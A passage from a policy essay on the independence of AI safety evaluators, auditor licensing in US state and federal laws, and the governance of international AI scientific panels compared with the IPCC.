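- By 31 December 2026, form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

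The pledges are voluntary, and companies face no penalty for missing the dates, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). None of the pledges sets a deadline for finishing the audit, requires the auditor to publish anything, or restricts who may do the audit. A company could therefore keep its pledge by signing a contract with any firm on December 31 and receiving a private report a year later.

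Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who would audit the auditors and called the accord's treatment of audits a "giant loophole". Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter rules on who may audit would probably bring it business. The objection is still sound, since anyone can check it against the list of commitments.

The short deadline could help good evaluators for a few weeks. Six rich companies need auditors at once, few organisations are qualified, and a well-funded one such as METR can refuse a contract that forbids publication. But the deadline also favours large consultancies, which can supply staff quickly and are used to confidential work. The White House is also considering turning the accord into binding rules, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. If it does, the rules may copy the terms companies negotiate this winter.

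### From regulatory markets to IVO laws

State laws on AI verification borrow from regulatory markets, an idea that Jack Clark and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed in 2019. Clark worked at OpenAI at the time and later co-founded Anthropic. Under their plan, licensed private regulators would compete to find good ways of achieving the results the government wanted, and those that failed would lose their licences. Bova and colleagues' simulation tests a version of this plan in which companies must hire such regulators.

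The plan has three essential parts: regulators are licensed, companies must use a licensed regulator, and the government is able to judge the results. American legislators have so far adopted these parts separately. The table relies on Kalkar and colleagues' survey of the laws.

| Law or bill | Status | Must developers have an audit? | Who approves auditors | Conditions on auditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
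| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | No | The state's Government Operations Agency | Must show "expertise, independence, and documented methods" |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | No, it creates a pilot | Department of Consumer Protection, up to five bodies | Must be expert-led and assess systems against state standards |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Yes, yearly from 2028, for large frontier developers | No named body | Must be "competent" and "financially independent" of frontier companies |
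| FRONTIER AI Act (federal) | Introduced July 2026 | Yes, every six months, for very large developers | Department of Commerce | Must hold a federal licence |

California approves verifiers but does not require any developer to use one. Another California law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029, which will at least identify them. Illinois requires audits but seems to leave developers to find their own auditors. None of the three enacted state laws takes both the choice of auditor and the payment away from the developer, as the Gujarat experiment did.

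The phrase "financially independent" in Illinois's law could exclude any auditor that relies on a developer's fees, in which case somebody else would have to pay for audits, or it could merely forbid auditors from owning shares in the developer. The law's value as a safeguard depends on which reading regulators and courts adopt before 2028, and developers and auditors both have reasons to prefer the looser one.

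In Connecticut, a company whose system an approved body has verified can use the result as evidence in its defence in civil cases. Early drafts of California's bill offered certified developers stronger protection against lawsuits. Such rewards encourage companies to volunteer for verification, but they also make a lenient verdict more valuable. Credit-rating agencies had a similar problem, because a high rating helped an issuer sell its bonds. Approving five bodies rather than one gives a Connecticut company five chances to find a lenient one, unless the state records every assessment that a company starts.

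A federal discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. Its supporters can argue that few organisations will audit a developer if one missed flaw could bankrupt them. But the threat of lawsuits also discourages false clearances. In the worked example of the economic models, an arbiter that loses less if exposed is cheaper to influence. A cap on damages would protect small evaluators without removing the threat entirely.

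Illinois's audits and the two federal proposals also concentrate on catastrophic risk. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Kalkar and colleagues argue that this approach lets developers set the agenda and neglects more common harms, such as a faulty system for screening job applicants. Developers and the safety movement both have reason to favor a focus on catastrophic risk, so balanced pressure from the two groups would not correct the omission.

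### Three proposals for independence

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, published the AEF-1 standard in December 2025. Members of METR and several similar organisations helped to write it. According to Adan and colleagues, it requires evaluators to have at least the ability to put open-ended questions to a model, enough computing power and time, and control over their methods and how they present their results. Evaluators must also be open about how they worked. Anyone who owns shares in the developer, or has a close relative who does, must recuse themselves.

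AEF-1 costs little and needs no legislation. In the Epoch case, a report that followed it should at least have told readers who had access and on what terms. But it applies only when a developer has agreed to an evaluation, and nobody can force the developer to accept its conditions. It also does little to stop an evaluator that meets every condition from going easy on the developer in the hope of being invited back.

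Brundage and colleagues want stronger rules that would make disclosure of financial relationships mandatory, standardise contracts so that companies cannot shop for a favourable auditor, and impose waiting periods on people moving between auditors and developers in either direction. They also propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that inspects financial auditors, with power to withdraw accreditation. They say only that alternative payment arrangements need urgent exploration.

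They add a scale of four assurance levels, which would let readers tell a quick check from a deep one and stop a company from presenting a three-day test as a full audit. The first level describes the best current practice. At the second, which they recommend the most advanced developers adopt soon, auditors see more private information and rely less on what companies tell them. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do this.

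Kalkar and colleagues propose a pooled fund so that developers would neither pay evaluators directly nor choose them. Companies would pay into the fund on a sliding scale. Evaluators would bid by submitting a plan stating the question, the methods and the evidence they needed, and a committee with fixed terms would choose among the qualified bidders. A company could object to an evaluator because of a documented conflict of interest, but could not pick a replacement.

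Their plan also closes off several ways to influence a result after the evaluator is chosen. An evaluator could report that it had too little evidence to judge, so a developer could not secure a pass by withholding data. Evaluators would earn nothing extra for a favourable verdict or for finding more failures. Part of the fund would pay for retesting, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block. Every evaluation would end with a public statement of the result and its limits. The full report would go only to the company and the oversight body, and to a regulator or court when the company had something to correct.

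| | AEF-1 | Brundage and colleagues | Kalkar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator | Developer | Developer, under standard terms | Fund's committee |
| Who pays | Anyone, subject to conflict rules | Mostly the developer for now | All developers, through compulsory fees |
| Needs a new law | No | For the overseer | Yes |

The compulsory fund fits the evidence from older fields best because it addresses both how evaluators are chosen and how they are paid. It is also the hardest to create, and it still leaves many decisions to the committee. The first two proposals are compatible with it and could start immediately. A developer committed to independent evaluation could already publish its evaluation contracts.

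Each proposal comes from people with a stake in it. Evaluators wrote AEF-1. The 2026 auditing paper has contributors from METR, Apollo, Epoch AI and other organisations that might do the audits. Two of Kalkar's co-authors organise a testing programme of the kind their paper recommends, and the paper says openly that evaluation should not be left to the developers and one "ideological camp". Legislators should therefore be wary of letting any of these groups alone define who counts as qualified, though these interests don't make the proposals wrong.

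### Too few auditors, and who licenses them

There are not yet enough qualified evaluators to staff such a system. Kalkar and colleagues report that the pool is small and overlaps heavily with developers' staff and contractors. Strict waiting periods and conflict rules would shrink it further. The leading laboratories release a new model about every two months, so a check every six months would come after about three releases, and an annual check after about six. The only practical approach seems to be to start with a few developers while the fund pays to train more evaluators.

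The leading developers could easily pay for thorough assessments. If each one cost $5 million (an invented figure), assessing six developers twice a year would cost $60 million, less than METR alone raised in commitments over six months of 2026. The same assessment could ruin a start-up or a university group, so a flat fee would protect the largest companies from competition, an outcome that critics of safety rules warn about. A sliding scale based on revenue and risk would avoid most of that.

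Developers' best objection is the need for secrecy. Evaluators with deep access become targets for thieves. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Developers can reasonably ask for security checks and keep details of weapons-related tests out of public reports. They have a weaker case for deciding alone which findings are too sensitive to publish, because they will often treat embarrassing findings as too sensitive. Giving an oversight body the full report would let it see what was redacted from the public version.

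The licensing body then becomes the target for capture. Whoever issues the licences can bias evaluations without altering any report, by approving only evaluators whose outlook it favours. The FRONTIER AI Act would put the Commerce Department in charge of licensing, and the department replaced the director of its own testing centre after four days. An administration hostile to the safety movement could refuse to license METR, and a sympathetic one could license only METR. An Ohio bill would leave licensing to the state's attorney general, an elected politician.

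Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the overseer could be a private nonprofit, like the organisation that accredits American engineering degrees. This would partly shield licensing from elections, but the organisation would draw its experts from the same small group of developers, evaluators and safety researchers. Published criteria, written reasons for every refusal and a right of appeal to a court would expose a biased licensor more reliably than changing its legal form would. Having several overseers, each licensing for its own state, would also make capture harder, though the federal discussion draft would override some state laws on AI.

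## Case histories: scientific panels and eminent scientists

Unlike an evaluator such as METR, which depends on one company for its evidence, a scientific panel mostly reviews research that is already public, so no single developer can shut it out. Anyone who wants to influence such a panel has to change who its members are, which subjects they cover or how they word the result.

Three international panels now assess AI. After the Bletchley summit, Britain commissioned the International AI Safety Report from Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the editions of January 2025 and February 2026. The UN General Assembly created its 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The European Commission announced the 60 members of the AI Act's scientific panel in June 2026.

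| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | EU panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the members | The chair picks the writers; governments nominate advisers | The Secretary-General proposes, the General Assembly appoints | The Commission |
| Who can remove them | No stated rule | No stated rule | The Commission or its AI Office, for breaking the panel's rules |
| Rules on interests | A general principle of transparency | Members must disclose, but not publicly | Public declarations, and no job with an AI provider |
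| Who pays the secretariat | The UK government | The UN and voluntary donors | The Commission |
| Can governments change the text? | They comment, but the chair decides | No | No |
| Recorded dissent | Government nominees may add footnotes or an appendix | No published procedure | No rule |

### Who controls each panel

The chair of the Safety Report holds most of the power over it. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which set the procedures for the first report, gives the chair the final say over the scope, the writers and the wording. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated an adviser (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Advisers comment on drafts and can have any remaining objections printed, a right that the scientists who write the report do not have. A government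 would struggle to soften a finding under these rules, but little would correct a biased chair.

Britain also has some influence through the secretariat, which UK AISI hosts. The UK government (2025) agreed to keep providing it until the countries involved find it an international home. The secretariat collates the advisers' comments, coordinates edits and advises the chair on whom to recruit. It belongs to a ministry that signs agreements with AI developers.

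The UN panel has a broader base. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets three-year terms and allows no more than two members to share a nationality or an employer. The open call drew more than 2,600 applications. The founding resolution has no procedure for dismissing a member. This protects members who offend a government, but also members who hide a conflict of interest, although the UN's general rules on experts' conduct apply. Governments have collective leverage because the Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms during a review due in 2027.

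The findings of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI need no UN approval, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The staff who help with drafting answer to the panel on content. But the UN's technology office coordinates the secretariat, a job member states had been unwilling to give it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund for money and other help, without giving amounts.

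The EU panel has the strictest conflict rules and some formal powers. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), a majority of members can send the AI Office an alert about a dangerous model, and the office has two weeks to act on the alert or close it. A member leading a task can ask the office to demand information from a developer if a third of the panel agrees, though the office may refuse.

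The Commission has considerable control over the panel. It appoints the members, names the chair on the panel's recommendation and chooses who handles most tasks. It can dismiss members only for breaking the rules, so it could not lawfully remove the whole panel the way the American health secretary removed the vaccine committee. But terms last two years, and an expert who wants a second term has a reason not to annoy the Commission. The secretariat may also withhold an opinion that would disclose "strategic interests of the Union", a phrase broad enough to cover a finding that embarrassed a European developer.

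### Governments that withheld support

The United States backed the first Safety Report but not the 2026 edition, as Bengio confirmed, and IISD's list of countries advising on that edition omits it. In February 2026 the American delegate forced a recorded vote on the UN panel's members and lost 117 to 2; only Paraguay voted with the United States. The delegate called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and Ukraine complained that Russia's nominee had close links to Russian institutions, including a management role at a state-owned bank. Britain voted for the panel but urged its members to publish how they would weigh evidence and handle disagreement.

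Better procedures could address the Ukrainian and British concerns, but they could not satisfy a government that objects to the panel's existence. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), President Trump has also dismissed the existential risks of AI as a "hoax".

Supporters of the panel disagreed about how independent it should be. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that developing countries wanted governments to have more say in nominations and some part in guiding the panel, while richer countries opposed any such role for governments.

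### Complaints about balance

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) published *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* a week after the UN panel's report came out. They argued that the report put the most advanced models and catastrophic risk first and covered existing harms less thoroughly. They noted that this emphasis matched the research of some of the panel's best-known members. They also objected that the panel relied on developers' own results after warning against developers assessing themselves. They did not claim that anyone had captured the panel.

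Dignum, like Bengio, is a party to this argument. She sat on the UN body that proposed the panel, as the article discloses. The journalists who investigated the EU's earlier expert group reported that she threatened to leave that group unless it removed a section on long-term risks.

The UN report's contents only partly support the complaint. The chapters on human rights, culture and children take up about five pages, compared with about three for security and the environment combined. Three of the eight headline findings concern concentrated power or unequal access. But the summary warns of "catastrophic outcomes", and ministers may remember that phrase better than the space given to other topics.

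Bengio described the drafting to the General Assembly in June (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). He said the whole panel chose the seven working groups, members picked which to join, and every member could read every draft and attend every meeting. This suggests that no small group could have settled the text alone, but outsiders have no minutes to check this against.

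According to the Council on Foreign Relations, four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. Four members cannot win a vote on their own, but they have more leverage in a body that seeks consensus. The UN says that members serve in a personal capacity and disclose their interests, which would reassure more people if the disclosures were public.

The panel's mandate is to document disagreement as well as consensus, yet the report includes only a notice that members broadly agree and need not endorse every point. Ressa told the Assembly that consensus had a cost and that the report was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". That description assumes the omitted views were more alarming than the report, but readers cannot tell whether any members found the text too alarming.

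The charge of tilting towards catastrophic risk fits the EU panel better. Its members include Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded the evaluator Apollo Research, and a researcher from the Center for AI Safety, according to that center's *Research Scientist Mantas Mazeika Appointed to the EU AI Act Scientific Panel* (2026). The University of Cambridge announced that five people on the panel, including the chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, are current or former members of a single Cambridge research centre. The panel also includes Bengio and a scientist who helped lead the safety chapter of the EU code of practice.

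Much of this follows from the panel's task, which is to advise on systemic risks from general-purpose models. Many of the people who have tested those models come from the safety movement. Ten other members belong to ELLIS (2026), a European network of machine-learning researchers, and several members are lawyers or ethicists. The conflict-of-interest rules have a more troubling gap. They bar an expert from having a contract with an AI provider that could affect the expert's independence, but do not mention contracts held by the expert's employer. An evaluator whose organisation tests models for developers would have to declare the connection but might still be eligible.

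The panels also share members, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent sources would be. Bengio sits on all three. Bernhard Schölkopf advises the Safety Report and belongs to the UN panel, and Maksym Andriushchenko writes for the Safety Report and belongs to the EU panel. The UN report's warning of an "evidence dilemma" uses a term that appeared in the Safety Report the year before.

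### Line-by-line approval at the climate panel

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, gives governments far more power than any of the AI panels does. Its 195 member governments agree on the outline of each report, nominate many of the authors and elect the scientists who choose among the nominees. Unpaid authors write the drafts, and outside experts and governments review them. Governments then accept the full report, which can run to thousands of pages, without editing its sentences.

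The Summary for Policymakers is the part that officials read, and governments approve it line by line. Delegates and lead authors meet for about a week, put each sentence on a screen and revise it until no government objects. The authors can refuse wording that contradicts their chapters. A government that still disagrees can ask to have its view recorded.

When so many governments must agree, almost everything needs negotiating. If each of 195 governments independently had a 1% chance of objecting to a given sentence, the chance of at least one objection would be 86%. Under the same assumptions, it would be 33% for a panel of 40 scientists.

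The evidence on whether approval weakens the text is mixed. Katharine Mach and colleagues compared drafts with approved summaries in a 2016 study and found that government review and approval usually made them longer, by 17% to 53%. The exceptions were politically sensitive passages on which delegates could not agree, and those shrank. (Some of the researchers had helped to run the IPCC's work.)

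The best-known case of governments cutting a summary came in Berlin in 2014, when they removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income. The economist Robert Stavins, who co-led the chapter on international cooperation, complained that delegates had deleted almost 75% of the summary's section on that subject because they would approve only wording that made no government uncomfortable.

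The evidence itself stayed in the longer report, and the IPCC also publishes its drafts, reviewers' comments and authors' replies. Anyone could compare the two versions and see what the politicians had removed. The AI panels would gain a good deal by publishing a similar record, and they could do so without giving governments a veto.

Supporters of approval by governments say it commits them to the science, since a minister can hardly reject a sentence that the ministry's own delegate accepted. That commitment did not survive a change of government in the United States, which Trump ordered to withdraw from the IPCC in January 2026.

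The procedure is also hard to copy because it is slow. The Council on Foreign Relations puts an IPCC cycle at six to seven years, whereas the UN's AI panel published within five months of its appointment. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) proposed, as a compromise, that states review the AI panel's work but decide by a two-thirds vote, with dissent in footnotes. A single government could not then hold up a sentence, although a large bloc still could.

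### The 2010 review and the conflict policy

The IPCC had no conflict-of-interest policy for most of its history. In 2010, after critics found errors in its 2007 report, including a baseless claim that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, the UN and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council to review its procedures. The council, an organisation of national science academies, judged the process successful overall but recommended a strict conflict-of-interest policy for leaders and authors. It also recommended that governments submit written comments before the approval meeting.

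The IPCC adopted a conflict-of-interest policy in 2011. Authors and leaders declare their interests in confidence, and a committee reviews the forms. The policy distinguishes a conflict of interest, where someone stands to gain, from bias, a strongly held opinion. Experts with strong opinions may serve, but the team should be balanced with people who hold other views. A policy from IAP, the academies' network, likewise accepts that a panel may need one strong view to balance another.

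That same spring, the IPCC publicised a report on renewable energy with the claim that renewables could supply close to 80% of the world's energy by 2050. The figure came from one of more than 160 scenarios the report reviewed. A Greenpeace employee had co-written that scenario and was also a lead author of the chapter that assessed it. Many other authors had checked the chapter, so this does not amount to capture, but the IPCC had led its publicity with a campaign group's most hopeful figure.

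Industry and the US government also tried to influence the IPCC through its leadership. In 2001 an ExxonMobil lobbyist sent the White House a memo asking whether Robert Watson, the panel's chair, could be replaced at the request of the United States. The following year the United States backed Rajendra Pachauri of India, who beat Watson by 76 votes to 49. The memo does not prove that ExxonMobil caused the change, and many developing countries had their own reasons to want a chair from India. The panel's findings did not soften under Pachauri, and its next major report called global warming "unequivocal".

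Replacing an IPCC chair has limited value because the chair does not control the wording of the reports. A government could expect to gain more by installing a friendlier successor to Bengio as chair of the AI Safety Report, since that chair has control over the wording.

### Scientists on different sides

People who never read a panel's report may still ask which famous scientist to believe. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the same technology. Hinton and Bengio think AI could cause a catastrophe, while LeCun has called the idea that it threatens humanity "complete B.S." Neither their credentials nor a list of their financial ties can settle who is right.

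| Scientist | Position | Main roles | Funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Fears losing control of advanced AI | Professor in Montreal; founder of the institute Mila; co-president of LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer AI | LawZero's first donors included the Future of Life Institute, Open Philanthropy, Jaan Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences |
| Yann LeCun | Thinks extinction fears are baseless | Professor at New York University; long-time head of AI research at Meta; left in 2025 to found an AI company | Meta until 2025, then his company's investors |
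| Timnit Gebru | Thinks talk of extinction distracts from present harms | Founder of the research institute DAIR; formerly co-led Google's ethical AI team | DAIR's first donors included the Ford and MacArthur foundations and Open Society |

The order of events suggests that money does not simply explain these scientists' opinions. Bengio signed the letter calling for a pause in 2023, two years before LawZero existed. LeCun kept his opinion after leaving Meta. Gebru criticised large language models while Google employed her, and lost the job in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on them (she says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned). Money that arrives after an opinion cannot have caused it, though it can give one opinion much more reach than another.

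Sceptics have also worked on Bengio's project. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who argues that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will spread slowly, has been a senior adviser to the Safety Report. His role partly answers the charge of one-sidedness, although advisers don't decide the text.

### How coalitions pick their experts

A coalition can promote scientists who already agree with it, without changing anyone's mind, just as a company can fund academics who already agree with it. If 1,000 people are qualified to speak about AI risk and only 5% hold the view the coalition wants, it still has 50 sincere experts to choose from.

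During the fight over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, supporters could cite Hinton and Bengio, and opponents could cite LeCun and Andrew Ng, a former head of Google's main AI research team. A legislator who heard two eminent people on each side might have concluded that the field was evenly split, and could not have checked this from the testimony.

Surveys are a partial remedy because nobody handpicks the experts. In one published in 2024, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers about long-term outcomes. The median respondent put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5%, and between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, put it at 10% or more. Only about 15% of those invited took part, and Open Philanthropy had funded the group that ran the survey. Still, the answers are less extreme than those of the experts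 either coalition would put forward.

Coalitions also gain credentials from panels. When the EU named its panel, the Center for AI Safety, ELLIS and Cambridge each announced its own members' appointments. This is ordinary institutional pride, but it means a seat adds credibility to whatever its holder says elsewhere.

### What campaigning costs an arbiter

Experiments suggest that scientists can take some public positions without much damage to their credibility. John Kotcher and colleagues showed 1,235 Americans social media posts by an invented climate scientist. The scientist's credibility stayed high in five of six versions, including some that urged action on climate change, and fell only when the post called for building more nuclear power plants. The loss of credibility may depend more on the particular policy than on advocacy itself.

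The effect of an endorsement on trust also depends on the audience. After the journal Nature endorsed Joe Biden in 2020, Floyd Zhang surveyed about 4,000 Americans and told a randomly chosen group of them about the endorsement. Trump supporters who learned of it trusted the journal much less and were less willing to take its information on Covid, while Biden supporters' views hardly changed. A loss of trust on only one side is the most damaging kind for an arbiter.

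Bengio is exposed to this risk. In October 2025, while preparing the 2026 Safety Report, he signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. The report's procedures forbid policy recommendations, but even a strictly neutral report can lose readers who oppose the ban. But a rule against taking public positions would remove some of the best-informed people from public debate and leave more of it to lobbyists.

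A panel could ask only its chairs not to sign policy statements during their terms, since ordinary members speak for the panel less often. It could also balance its chairs' views on AI risk. The UN resolution requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country, but neither Bengio nor Ressa is sceptical about the dangers of AI. Electing a co-chair who doubted the catastrophic risks would make a shared finding harder for either side to dismiss, although the members would first have to agree on who counts as a sceptic.
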